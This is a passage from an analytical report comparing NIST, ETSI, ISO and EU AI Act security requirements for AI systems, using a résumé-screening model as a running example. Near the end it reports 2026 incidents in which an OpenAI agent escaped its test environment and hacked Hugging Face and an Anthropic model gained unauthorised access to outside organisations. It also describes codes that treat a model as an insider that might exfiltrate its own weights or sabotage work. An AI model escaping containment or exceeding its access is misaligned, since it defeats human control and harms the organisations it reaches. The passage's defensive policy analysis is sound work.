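NIST applies its CM-02 guidance to training and maintenance but not to deployment. This is odd, because the inference server also depends on machine-learning libraries that an attacker could tamper with. NIST may intend maintenance to include the running server, but the next draft should make that clear.

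### Two controls from outside the baseline

SC-07(10) normally covers data crossing a network boundary. For example, a company might look for unusually large transfers to an unknown address. NIST adds protection against people who get information out of a deployed model by using the application, and links the control to model extraction and to attacks that reveal training data.

A firewall can block a connection to a suspicious server, but the company wants to allow answers to customers' queries. Someone has to decide whether a series of ordinary answers reveals too much about the model or the applicants in its training data. NIST suggests testing whether an attacker could feed the model data that makes further extraction easier, and testing more or less often depending on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

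NIST applies this guidance only to deployment and maintenance. It reasons that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, and that ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it then. The claim about prevention is plausible, since outsiders can't usually query a model that is still in training. The claim about harm is harder to accept, because a training cluster can hold the complete training data and, by the end of the run, the finished weights. A thief could copy these without querying the model.

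SC-05(03), denial-of-service monitoring, normally involves watching for signs that an attack is exhausting a system's resources. The AI version says that uncontrolled queries and activity outside known limits should trigger an alert. NIST also wants organisations to prevent a model from causing its own denial of service through repeated, uncontrolled updates. The résumé model could do this if each new hiring outcome started another round of training and the training jobs used up the cluster's capacity.

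The guidance for SC-05(03) also covers corrupted data and altered test samples that degrade a model's performance. Those are mainly integrity problems, since a server can be fully available while its model gives bad answers. NIST links this control to model extraction rather than to energy-latency attacks, which are also in its taxonomy and are the closest match to a denial of service. The link makes some sense because both extraction and overload can involve many queries. However, an organisation that relied on the cross-reference might not realise that a single input that requires heavy computation can also strain the system.

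### Where the overlay puts the line

Five of the eleven controls are in the moderate baseline, but the baseline doesn't separate conventional security from AI-specific security. Threat modelling is outside it, although software developers practised threat modelling long before poisoned training data was a concern. Automated monitoring is in the baseline, but NIST now expects it to identify poisoning and evasion, which researchers still find difficult.

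It is more useful to separate AI-specific from conventional requirements within each control. In all eleven controls, NIST keeps the existing requirement and adds AI guidance to the discussion. It also fills in a value for one of them, vulnerability scanning, which an organisation should do when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The AI-specific part is therefore mostly guidance on an existing control, even where the control is new to the organisation.

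Pillitteri and Vassilev of NIST expected the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any software. In their example, they matched model poisoning to controls already in NIST's catalogue, such as least privilege, malicious code protection, input validation and supply-chain checks.

Discussion text is easy to overlook, however. An auditor who checks only the requirement for automated monitoring could pass the résumé company because it has a tool that monitors its servers, even if the company has no way of noticing false hiring outcomes. NIST's wording is also weak in places, since an organisation often only "considers" a measure. If NIST wants auditors to check for AI-specific monitoring, it should put at least some of the guidance into the requirements.

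NIST listed another 48 controls and enhancements as candidates for the overlay, a list labelled the "parking lot" in the workshop slides. They range from event logging and penetration testing to differential privacy and automatic voltage controls for power equipment. At the workshop, NIST asked whether the list was too long or too short, and whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which people would stop using the overlay. It also asked whether readers could quickly tell what was specific to AI and what came from existing controls. With the present structure, they would have to compare the overlay's discussion with the original catalogue to find out.

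### A start-up without the baseline

The weakest part of the method is how it treats enhancements. NIST says the overlay may include an enhancement without its base control because it assumes the organisation has implemented the base control in the underlying IT system. All six of the worked controls outside the baseline are enhancements, so they all depend on this assumption.

Suppose a ten-person start-up sells résumé-screening software, and a large customer asks it to follow the overlay. The start-up has never used SP 800-53. It tests whether the model's answers reveal anything about past applicants, as NIST suggests under SC-07(10), but it hasn't implemented SC-07, the base control that would separate its storage from the internet. An outsider finds the storage folder and downloads the applicants' records and the model weights, which testing the model's answers does nothing to prevent.

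The other three controls could fail in similar ways. The start-up might monitor queries under SC-05(03) but have no protection against a flood of network traffic, which could take the server offline before anyone read the alert. It might give each pipeline a separate account under AC-06 but leave a former employee's administrator account active. It might keep an accurate CM-02 record of every machine-learning library but leave a known flaw in one of them unpatched.

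The candidate list wouldn't solve these problems. It includes the base controls for denial-of-service protection (SC-05) and malicious code protection (SI-03), but not the one for boundary protection. Neither the eleven worked controls nor the 48 candidates include account management or patching, and none comes from the catalogue's identification and authentication family, which covers logins. That omission matters because attackers quickly find model servers that don't require a password, as the honeypot study by Elzer and colleagues shows.

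NIST states its assumptions openly, and a careful reader would know that the overlay adds to a security programme rather than replacing one. But customers, managers and auditors may mistake a completed overlay for evidence about the whole system.

The assumption is also demanding. The moderate baseline contains well over 200 controls and enhancements, and a start-up has no general duty to implement them. A federal agency does have to use the catalogue, but it could classify a small AI tool as low-impact. The low baseline is shorter and omits least privilege, so the agency could follow the rules and still lack some of the controls that NIST assumes.

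### A research cluster outside the main network

A large organisation can have the same problem in one part of its infrastructure. For example, a company's office network and customer systems might meet the moderate baseline, while its researchers train models on a separate cluster they set up themselves. The researchers share an administrator account for convenience, and the cluster doesn't send its logs to the company's security team.

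The company can truthfully say it has implemented the baseline, but it hasn't done so on the cluster that produces its models. NIST assumes the base controls are in place on the IT system beneath the machine learning, so the company hasn't met that assumption. An employee filling in the overlay could easily miss this, because NIST also describes the baseline as implemented by the organisation as a whole.

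Pillitteri and Vassilev saw this risk in 2025, noting that "Not all controls are applied to all system components". Their method ended with a gap analysis, in which an organisation would check which existing controls addressed the AI-specific risks. This step is the most likely to reveal that nobody has secured the cluster. At the January 2026 workshop, the gap analysis was still one of the four steps, but the slide on the predictive AI overlay listed its content as "TBD" (to be determined).

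NIST's guidance on exfiltration is least helpful for the cluster, because it leaves securing training to ordinary IT methods. Research teams may find better advice in NIST's separate overlay for high-performance computing. That overlay appears as an example in the workshop slides, but the AI outline contains no instruction to use it.

For threat modelling, NIST assumes that an organisation's methods are consistent whether it trains the model itself, another group in the organisation does or a vendor supplies it. But a company may know very little about how a vendor tested its model, and NIST's assumption doesn't give it any evidence. A contract could require the vendor to explain its methods.

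### Alternatives to the assumption

NIST seems to know that the assumption is debatable. In the outline, it asked for other ways to identify the controls an organisation already has, and said it intended to revisit the moderate baseline after getting feedback. At the workshop, it asked whether the baseline adequately captured the risks of AI systems, whether it could miss emerging risks, and what else NIST might use.

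The published accounts don't show how people answered. NIST listed ten themes from the workshop, including AI agents, testing and the need for consistent terms, but not the baseline. The abstract of the longer *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) mentions an update on the overlays but doesn't include the baseline among its key themes either. The more than 1,400 comments NIST reported receiving were on a different document, the Cyber AI Profile.

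NIST could instead write self-contained overlays, since its definition allows an overlay to be a fully specified set of controls that doesn't depend on a baseline. A start-up would then have everything in one place. But NIST would have to repeat much of the baseline in each overlay and keep all the copies up to date, and organisations that already had the controls would gain nothing from the repetition.

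Starting from the low baseline would make the assumption easier to meet. NIST would then have to add controls such as least privilege to the overlay, which would be longer but would list those requirements explicitly. The lower starting point still wouldn't help an organisation with no baseline at all.

NIST's best solution would probably be to list prerequisites. For each enhancement, it could name the base control and ask the organisation to confirm that it covers the machines that store, train and run the model. The résumé start-up would have to write "no" beside boundary protection, and the large company would have to check its research cluster. This would add little to the outline, which already has an "Assumptions" entry for each control. Some of these entries are vague; for SI-03(08), for instance, NIST says only that malicious code protections "may already exist".

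NIST also has to decide where to address risks that SP 800-53 doesn't cover well. It asked workshop participants whether to cover them in the AI overlay, the main catalogue or companion documents. Adding controls to the catalogue would reach more organisations, but AI methods may change faster than NIST wants to change a catalogue that federal agencies have to use.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST takes a broader approach in a second document, IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The profile organises its advice under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many kinds of organisation use to manage security risks. The framework has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories that describe outcomes.

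An outcome is a result, such as only authorised users being able to log in, and a control is a measure that helps achieve it. The framework lets the organisation choose its controls. A profile applies the framework to a particular setting and sets priorities.

The profile has three focus areas: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for cybersecurity) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). The draft proposes a priority of 1, 2 or 3 for each subcategory in each area. Only Secure deals directly with the line between AI-specific and conventional requirements. It covers the AI system, its supply chain and anything else the system depends on. NIST counts data and machine-learning infrastructure as parts of the supply chain.

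Megas and colleagues put general and AI considerations in the same table, beside the outcome they relate to. A start-up reading about access to its model would also see the ordinary outcome, and would be more likely to notice that it had no proper login system. The overlay is more useful for someone setting up the accounts, because it details individual controls.

The profile also depends on existing security, though less heavily than the overlay does. It isn't intended to replace other frameworks, and its Secure area supplements existing good practice. But it doesn't assume that the reader has implemented a particular list of controls.

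Neither document yet gives smaller organisations everything they need. NIST reported that workshop participants wanted practical resources as well as strategic advice, especially for smaller or overwhelmed organisations. Participants also asked NIST not to make the profile too specific, because the technology changes quickly. If NIST leaves the details to the overlays, small companies will have to work from documents that assume a security baseline they may not have.

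### SP 800-218A and secure development

SP 800-218A extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general set of practices for writing software safely, to the development of generative AI and dual-use foundation models, which are large models that could also help people do serious harm. According to NIST, it identifies which model artifacts (the files and other products of development) are critical for security, and good practices for protecting them.

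NIST developed SP 800-218A as it did the overlays, by adding AI material to an established framework. SP 800-218A is organised around developers' work, whereas SP 800-53 is a catalogue for organisations that run all kinds of information systems. A developer could use SP 800-218A to decide how to handle model files during development, but it isn't a complete guide to running the service afterwards. It also isn't a close fit for a traditional résumé classifier, which is neither generative nor a foundation model.

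If it has the resources, NIST plans to use its overlay for AI developers to map the controls in SP 800-53 to the artifacts and practices in SP 800-218A, and to its draft guidance on managing the misuse of foundation models. Security teams could then see which familiar controls protect which parts of a model, and developers could find out what a security team means by a code such as CM-02. This could be particularly helpful because the two groups' training has little in common, as NIST heard from the cybersecurity community.

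### Where the documents stand

NIST is behind schedule on the overlays. It first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. But as of the project page's 20 October update, the newest overlay document was still the January outline.

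| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method of the overlays | Outline only; draft due by June 2026 not listed in October |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Outline only; draft due by June 2026 not listed in October |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Draft planned for 2026 or 2027 |
| IR 8605C | AI developers | Draft planned for 2026 or 2027 |
| IR 8605D | AI agents | Draft planned for 2026 or 2027 |
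| IR 8596 | Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025; still listed as a draft in August 2026 |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI and foundation models | Final since July 2024 |

NIST planned to finish the IR 8605 series in 2027 if it had the resources. That looks optimistic now that the first two drafts are late. An organisation can still use the January outline for ideas, but the eleven controls in it are not a finished set, since NIST chose them to illustrate the level of detail it intended.

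The Cyber AI Profile is further along. NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft with an initial public draft in 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May on the profile's content, technical additions and format, according to its announcement (NIST, 2026). NIST was still analysing the comments when it wrote the discussion paper for the last session (NIST, 2026).

The taxonomy behind the overlays is changing too. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks against AI agents and indexes them separately. Comments close on 18 December. The January outline refers to attacks by their codes in the 2025 edition, so NIST will have to check those references before it publishes the predictive AI overlay. The new index should be more useful for IR 8605D, on agents, because NIST can match the attacks listed there with controls.

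## Standards that put AI and conventional controls in one list

EN 304 223, the European Standard that ETSI adopted in December 2025, lists conventional controls such as access control and logging alongside AI-specific ones such as new tests of downloaded models. A start-up that has never used NIST's moderate baseline would find some of the controls it lacks there. A company that follows the standard is unlikely to neglect either kind of control completely, but it won't get much detail on either, and it won't gain a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

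### Thirteen principles and three main roles

EN 304 223 groups thirteen principles into five phases of a system's life. Four principles concern design, five development, one deployment, two maintenance and one the end of life, when an organisation disposes of its data and models. The principles contain 72 provisions, the same number that ETSI (2025) counted in the preceding technical specification. "Shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, while "should" marks a recommendation.

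ETSI treats AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity" but uses the term for any cybersecurity issue that its provisions address, and one of its principles is to secure the infrastructure. Its document is therefore broader than the EU's draft prEN 18282, and ETSI does not have to decide whether a threat such as a stolen password is specific to AI.

Most provisions name who has to act. If the résumé company hosts its own software, it is both a developer and a system operator, so nearly everything applies to it. If an employer installs the software on its own servers, the employer is a system operator too and takes on some of the duties, such as logging what the system and its users do. The company has to protect any API it offers to customers. If it finds an AI threat it can't resolve, it has to tell the employer, which has to tell the people who use the system. Either could also be a data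 custodian, depending on who controls the hiring records.

### Principle 6: infrastructure

The table below sorts the six infrastructure provisions into three categories. A conventional provision would make as much sense for a payroll system. A provision is "conventional with an AI reason" if it gives a familiar measure a new purpose or content. An AI-specific provision would make sense only for a system that has learned from data.

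| Provision | Who has to act | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-1: evaluate access control and identify measures to secure APIs, models, data and pipelines | Developers and system operators | Conventional |
| 5.2.2-2: protect an API offered to outsiders against attacks on the AI system | Developers | Conventional with an AI reason |
| 5.2.2-3: create separate environments for development and tuning | Developers | Conventional with an AI reason |
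| 5.2.2-4: publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Developers and system operators | Conventional |
| 5.2.2-5: create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans for the AI system | Developers and system operators | Conventional with an AI reason |
| 5.2.2-6: make sure cloud contracts support the other five provisions | Developers and system operators (recommended) | Conventional |

Read literally, the access control provision requires an organisation to evaluate its access controls and "identify appropriate measures", but not to put those measures in place. An assessor would probably expect the organisation to implement them anyway, and the next edition should make that requirement explicit.

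ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives example measures for each provision. These include a cap on API queries and software that flags unusual behaviour, such as a sudden run of repetitive queries from someone trying to copy the model. Banks use similar software to detect fraud, so the AI-specific part is knowing which patterns to look for.

Software companies have long kept unfinished work separate from the live service. The AI-specific addition is a rule that training data, unless it is public, may be present only in the training and development environments. This rule is hard to apply to the résumé model, which learns from hiring outcomes that recruiters enter in the live system. The company could copy those records into the training environment and argue that the originals are ordinary business records. The guide suggests anonymised or synthetic data for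 development. Engineers could then test the pipeline without seeing real applicants, but the final model would still need to learn from real outcomes.

The vulnerability disclosure provision doesn't specify whether the policy has to cover a model's behaviour. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors accept vulnerability reports under policies that don't mention AI. Such a vendor could claim to comply while rejecting a report about how its model responds to phrases planted in résumés.

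Incident plans need more adaptation. In one of the guide's examples, a team investigates after fraud signals from a fraud detection model jump 20%. The team isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and goes back to an earlier version of the model. An ordinary recovery plan might restore the poisoned model along with the servers from last night's backup.

The provision on cloud contracts is only a recommendation, perhaps because a small company can rarely negotiate with a large cloud provider. The guide describes a chatbot developer that switches model suppliers because the old one refused certain contract terms. The new supplier's terms include a ban on retraining models with customer data, an AI-specific requirement in an otherwise conventional contract.

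### Principles 7 and 12: supply chain and monitoring

| Provision | Who has to act | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.3-1: follow secure software supply chain processes | Developers and system operators | Conventional |
| 5.2.3-2: justify in writing any use of poorly documented or poorly secured models or components | System operators | Conventional with an AI reason |
| 5.2.3-2.1: assess the risks of those models or components and add controls | Developers and system operators | Conventional with an AI reason |
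| 5.2.3-2.2: share the written justification with end-users | System operators | Conventional with an AI reason |
| 5.2.3-3: rerun evaluations on released models before using them | Developers and system operators | AI-specific |
| 5.2.3-4: tell end-users before updating a model | System operators | Conventional with an AI reason |
| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | System operators | Conventional |
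| 5.4.2-2: analyse logs for breaches and unexpected model behaviour | System operators (recommended) | Conventional with an AI reason |
| 5.4.2-3: monitor the model's internal states where this helps security | Developers and system operators (recommended) | AI-specific |
| 5.4.2-4: monitor performance for changes that could affect security | Developers and system operators (recommended) | AI-specific |

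Rerunning evaluations is AI-specific because it tests what a model has learned. If the résumé company downloads a pre-trained language model, a cryptographic hash can confirm that it received the file the publisher released, but not that the model is safe. An evaluation might reveal poor or biased rankings, but it would probably miss a backdoor unless the test data included the trigger.

The rules on poorly documented models are lenient. In the guide's example, a vendor finds a fraud detection model on a public site that gives fewer false alarms than any competitor, but it has no documentation and its developer can't supply any. The vendor may still use the model and cite the commercial advantage as part of its justification, but it must assess the risks, in this case by scanning the file for malicious code, testing the model against hostile inputs and trying it first on low-risk cases. This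 leniency is realistic because many useful models are poorly documented, but an employer might reasonably expect stricter rules for a model that ranks job applicants.

Principle 7 also lists data custodians among the groups to which it mainly applies, but none of its six provisions gives them any duties. Principle 5, on protecting assets, refers readers to Principle 7 for details on securing data, but Principle 7 provides none. The omission is serious because training data is part of a model's supply chain. Principle 8 partly makes up for it by requiring records of public training data.

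The only requirement in Principle 12 is the conventional provision on logging. The three provisions on the model's behaviour are recommendations. A company could therefore meet every requirement on monitoring by keeping logs, without ever checking whether its rankings had changed.

ETSI may have avoided a stricter requirement because some of these methods are immature, and because a company that rents a model often can't see inside it. In the guide, the chatbot developer takes no action on internal states for that reason. For the fraud detection model, the guide suggests monitoring how much each variable affects the result. If location suddenly matters much less, criminals could have changed tactics or tampered with the data. Tracking performance over time is much easier, and the standard could at least require it for models that keep learning.

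Of the sixteen provisions in the three principles, five are conventional, eight are conventional but given for an AI-related reason, and three are AI-specific. As in NIST's overlays, most of the AI content is attached to conventional measures.

### The case for a single list

A single list works well for attacks that combine conventional and AI-specific weaknesses, such as altering training records with a stolen password, because nobody has to decide which document covers them. The access control provisions address the login, and Principle 5 requires checks on the data, including when the company revises the model in response to feedback. Principle 12 requires logs that could show who changed the records, and Principle 5 recommends being able to restore a known good state.

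The list also covers the theft of model weights from storage, which prEN 18282 probably leaves out. The term "proportionate protections" is vague, but developers are responsible for putting them in place where weights or training data could be confidential.

One audit could also cover the whole system. An assessor could follow an attack from the login page to the altered ranking and would be more likely to notice a step that neither the security team nor the data scientists were checking. A small company would avoid paying two assessors to ask about the same training cluster.

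### Shallow requirements and duplicate work

The main drawback is a lack of depth. None of the thirteen principles mentions encryption, passwords or firewalls. A start-up would learn that it needs access control, but not whether recruiters should need a second proof of identity to log in. NIST's moderate baseline is much more informative about conventional security.

Companion documents give some of the detail. The guide recommends multi-factor authentication, role-based access and specific encryption methods, but only as examples. Cadzow (2025), who chairs the committee behind the standard, lists another report that applies a general set of security measures, the Critical Security Controls, to AI.

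ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is the most detailed companion on infrastructure. It is for designers of the platforms that train and run models in data centres and at the network edge. It prohibits remote access to accounts with full administrative rights and requires secure boot, which checks that a machine starts with authentic software. Platforms must also isolate customers who share an AI chip and recover a training run after a fault or attack. A company that rents computing power would rely on its cloud provider to meet most of these requirements.

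An annex connects the platform requirements to EN 304 223, but it includes only access control and separate environments from Principle 6. The principle's provisions on APIs, vulnerability disclosure, incident plans and cloud contracts have no counterpart in the annex. Omitting the last three is understandable because they concern how an organisation behaves more than how a machine works.

The annex also classes the platform as a system operator. This could clarify the role of cloud companies, which EN 304 223 mentions mainly as parties to someone else's contract. But a platform is equipment, and a data centre owner, a cloud company and the résumé company might all operate parts of it, so they would still have to settle in their contracts who does what.

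A single list can also duplicate work for companies that already have good security. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will usually have an access policy, an incident plan and a way to review suppliers. EN 304 223 cites ISO/IEC 27001 only as a useful reference for Principle 3, on threats and risks. It has no rule for accepting the certificate as evidence, so an assessor might ask for the same evidence again.

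The wording of some provisions limits this problem. For example, organisations have to add AI content to their cybersecurity training programme rather than create a separate one. They also have to assess external components in line with their existing software development processes. ETSI could go further by listing which provisions an existing certificate can support and what AI evidence an organisation would still need.

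### Making the provisions testable

Many provisions are too general to test consistently. Two assessors could disagree about whether the résumé company's protections for its weights are "proportionate", or whether it has identified "appropriate" access controls.

The guide, TR 104 128, helps by applying each provision to four kinds of system: a chatbot built on another company's language model, a fraud detection model, a large language model offered through an API, and an open-access language model. Some of its examples are precise. In one, the chatbot developer fixes critical vulnerabilities in other companies' components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days. Others are less useful. An assessor can't test the language model provider against a limit of "X requests per minute per user", although the right number does depend on the service.

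ETSI excludes verifying conformity from the guide's scope, so the guide is not meant for assessors. It also allows other ways of meeting each provision, so a company could comply without following any of the examples. A company that copied the fraud detection example could still have weak security for its own system.

TS 104 216 is meant to explain how to assess whether an AI system conforms to EN 304 223. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, and there was no sign of a published version by early December. The advantage of a single audit is therefore mostly theoretical for now. A customer can ask the résumé company to follow EN 304 223, but there is no agreed test of whether it has.

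ETSI's work on connected consumer devices, such as smart speakers, offers a good precedent for such a document. Its standard also sets outcomes and leaves manufacturers to choose their own solutions, and a companion specification describes how to test devices against the standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as saying that the companion makes test results comparable.

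AI systems will be harder to assess, because the résumé model could pass a test on Monday and learn from false records on Tuesday. ETSI (2026) has published a separate method for this problem, TS 104 008, which replaces occasional audits with continuous, automated checks. The method could show that a company is still running its tests, but someone would have to choose tests that detect poisoning.

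ETSI has announced a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the thirteen principles to generative AI. It will cover subjects such as deepfakes and confidentiality, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

### No presumption of conformity

EN 304 223 doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the European Commission hasn't cited it for that purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists drafts under the Commission's request for AI Act standards, and EN 304 223 isn't among them. The Estonian standards catalogue's entry for the ETSI standard lists "None" under directives or regulations.

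There is no sign that this changed during 2026. The Commission could still cite the standard, but it would first have to decide whether such general provisions can support a legal presumption.

The standard still has some official weight. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Wired-Gov reports that the British government plans to align its code of practice on AI cybersecurity with the standard. The résumé company could use its work under EN 304 223 as evidence for Article 15 of the AI Act, particularly for the conventional measures that prEN 18282 excludes.

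### Adding AI to a security management system

A company with a mature security programme may prefer to extend it to AI rather than adopt a second list. If it already follows ISO/IEC 27001, it can add poisoned training data to the risks its security management system covers, although the standard doesn't describe how to test for poisoning.

ISO/IEC 42001, the counterpart for AI management, also covers matters outside security, such as transparency. The two standards share a structure, which makes them easier to combine (Pötsch, 2024, *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*). The résumé company could use one process for internal audits and management reviews, involving both security staff and data scientists.

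A third document, ISO/IEC 27090, is meant to provide the missing advice on threats. It covers how to detect and mitigate attacks throughout an AI system's life, and helps organisations understand the consequences of those attacks. Bezombes and colleagues placed it at the preparatory stage in March 2023, and Pötsch still described it as emerging in late 2024. A company should check whether ISO and IEC have published it before planning around it. Even the finished text would be guidance, so a company could use it to choose controls but couldn't be certified against it.

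In 2023, ENISA published a framework that arranges good practice in three layers: general cybersecurity for the infrastructure, AI-specific practice, and practice for a particular sector. A hospital using AI for diagnosis would secure its servers, test the model against hostile inputs and then add measures for medical settings. Like NIST, ENISA keeps conventional and AI-specific measures apart, but it includes the conventional layer instead of assuming that an organisation already has it.

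Pötsch compared ENISA's framework with IT-Grundschutz, a detailed German security framework that is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001. The method was to identify common uses of AI, describe the infrastructure behind them, match that infrastructure to existing Grundschutz modules and analyse the risks that remained. Modules on data protection, backups, cloud services, outsourcing and general software could already cover much of an AI system. Four new ones would cover the rest:

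- governance, including legal duties and oversight of AI security
- data, including training data and records of its source
- models, including manipulation
- platforms, including the secure setup and operation of AI services

Pötsch would put these modules in the security management system and leave wider questions, such as fairness and transparency, to a parallel system based on ISO/IEC 42001. The two systems still overlap on records of where data came from, which appear in both the proposed security module and the tasks of the AI management system. Both teams need these records, because they can help trace an attack and explain a poor model, but one team should be responsible for keeping them.

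The proposal is a plausible way to avoid duplicate work, and companies elsewhere could apply it to their own ISO/IEC 27001 systems. The evidence for it is limited because Pötsch outlined the modules and compared frameworks on paper, but didn't report a trial in a company or measure whether the new controls stopped attacks.

Pötsch also calls the approach an effective strategy for complying with Article 15 of the AI Act. That claim is too strong if the company relies only on the management system, because a certificate for the organisation isn't evidence about a particular model. The résumé company would need to include its training cluster in the scope of its ISO/IEC 27001 system, add poisoning and model extraction to its risk assessment, and keep test results for the model version it sells.

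## Protecting model weights and data centres

The AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable AI models to provide conventional security. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many tasks and become part of many products. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

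According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the developer has this duty even if the model reaches customers inside another company's product. If the résumé company built its software on such a model, the model's developer would have to protect the weights under Article 55, and the résumé company would still have to make its own system resilient under Article 15.

### How Article 55 differs from Article 15

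Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act may not cover the theft of a high-risk system's weights if the thief only copies them. Article 55 clearly covers copying, because a developer that lets someone copy its model hasn't protected it. Article 15(5) also mentions only "technical solutions", whereas Article 55 has no such limit, so background checks and staff training can count towards compliance with Article 55.

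The phrase "physical infrastructure" is less helpful because, read literally, it covers buildings, servers and cables but not the accounts and software that intruders often use to get in. The European Commission's *Recital 115* supports a wider reading. It mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with both cyber and physical access controls. In any case, a developer couldn't protect a model without securing the accounts that have access to it.

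### The security goal in the Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, but following it isn't conclusive evidence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The code therefore gives them less legal protection than a harmonised standard would.

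Commitment 6 of the code, on security, starts with a "security goal", in which the developer specifies the attackers its measures should withstand. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and future capabilities. The code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, but a company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect attacks from them.

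Appendix 4 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists 25 objectives, each with a measure for achieving it. To protect stored weights, for example, a developer keeps a register of every device that holds a copy, encrypts the files and sets up an alert for copying to an unmanaged device. Only people and programs that need access to the weights should have it, and the developer has to review their permissions at least every six months.

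Measures against insiders include background checks and training in recognising threats. The code also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. Developers should therefore run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. Developers test these measures with red teams, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and integrity tests for staff.

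The table sorts the 25 objectives by the weakness each one addresses. The middle column lists familiar security measures that the code applies specifically to model weights.

| Part of Appendix 4 | General security | Familiar measure applied to weights | AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| General measures, such as secure logins and patching | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection of stored weights | 0 | 6 | 0 |
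| Access to weights through software | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Insider threats | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Testing and monitoring | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 2 |

By this count, 23 of the 25 objectives are conventional. The two AI-specific ones are stopping a model from copying itself out of the system and checking training data for tampering. Even the first uses ordinary tools, such as virtual machines.

The AI-specific share is low partly because the code separates security from safety. It addresses jailbreaks, for example, in its rules on testing safety measures rather than in Appendix 4. The count therefore covers the code's protections against theft and sabotage, not its treatment of every attack on a model.

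A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This makes sense because developers' infrastructure varies. The rule on outside review is harder to defend. It requires independent validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a company is unlikely to decide that its own staff lack expertise.

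Commitment 6 also exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Stealing an exempt model would give an attacker little that they couldn't already get. The exemption will cover more models as freely available ones improve, but a company may still have commercial reasons to protect an exempt model's weights.

### Who signed, and the first requests for information

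The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Many of the 21 don't have a model with systemic risk, so that chapter doesn't apply to them. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules.

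TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign any of the code and that the first list included no Chinese companies. Article 55 still applies to developers that haven't signed if they place such a model on the EU market, but they have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

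Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protected their models and physical infrastructure (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The main concern was how they stopped people, or AI, from stealing a model. This is probably the clearest sign that the Commission treats conventional security as part of compliance with the AI Act.

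Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the AI Office's questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

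It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. However, Recital 115 calls for protection along "the entire model lifecycle", and signatories to the code have accepted that this includes development.

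Reading Article 55 to cover unreleased models makes more sense for theft, since a finished model is as useful to a thief before its release as after. But a recital can't override a definition, so the Commission may need lawmakers to change the text if it wants to enforce Article 55 against a company for a model the company never released.

### RAND's five security levels

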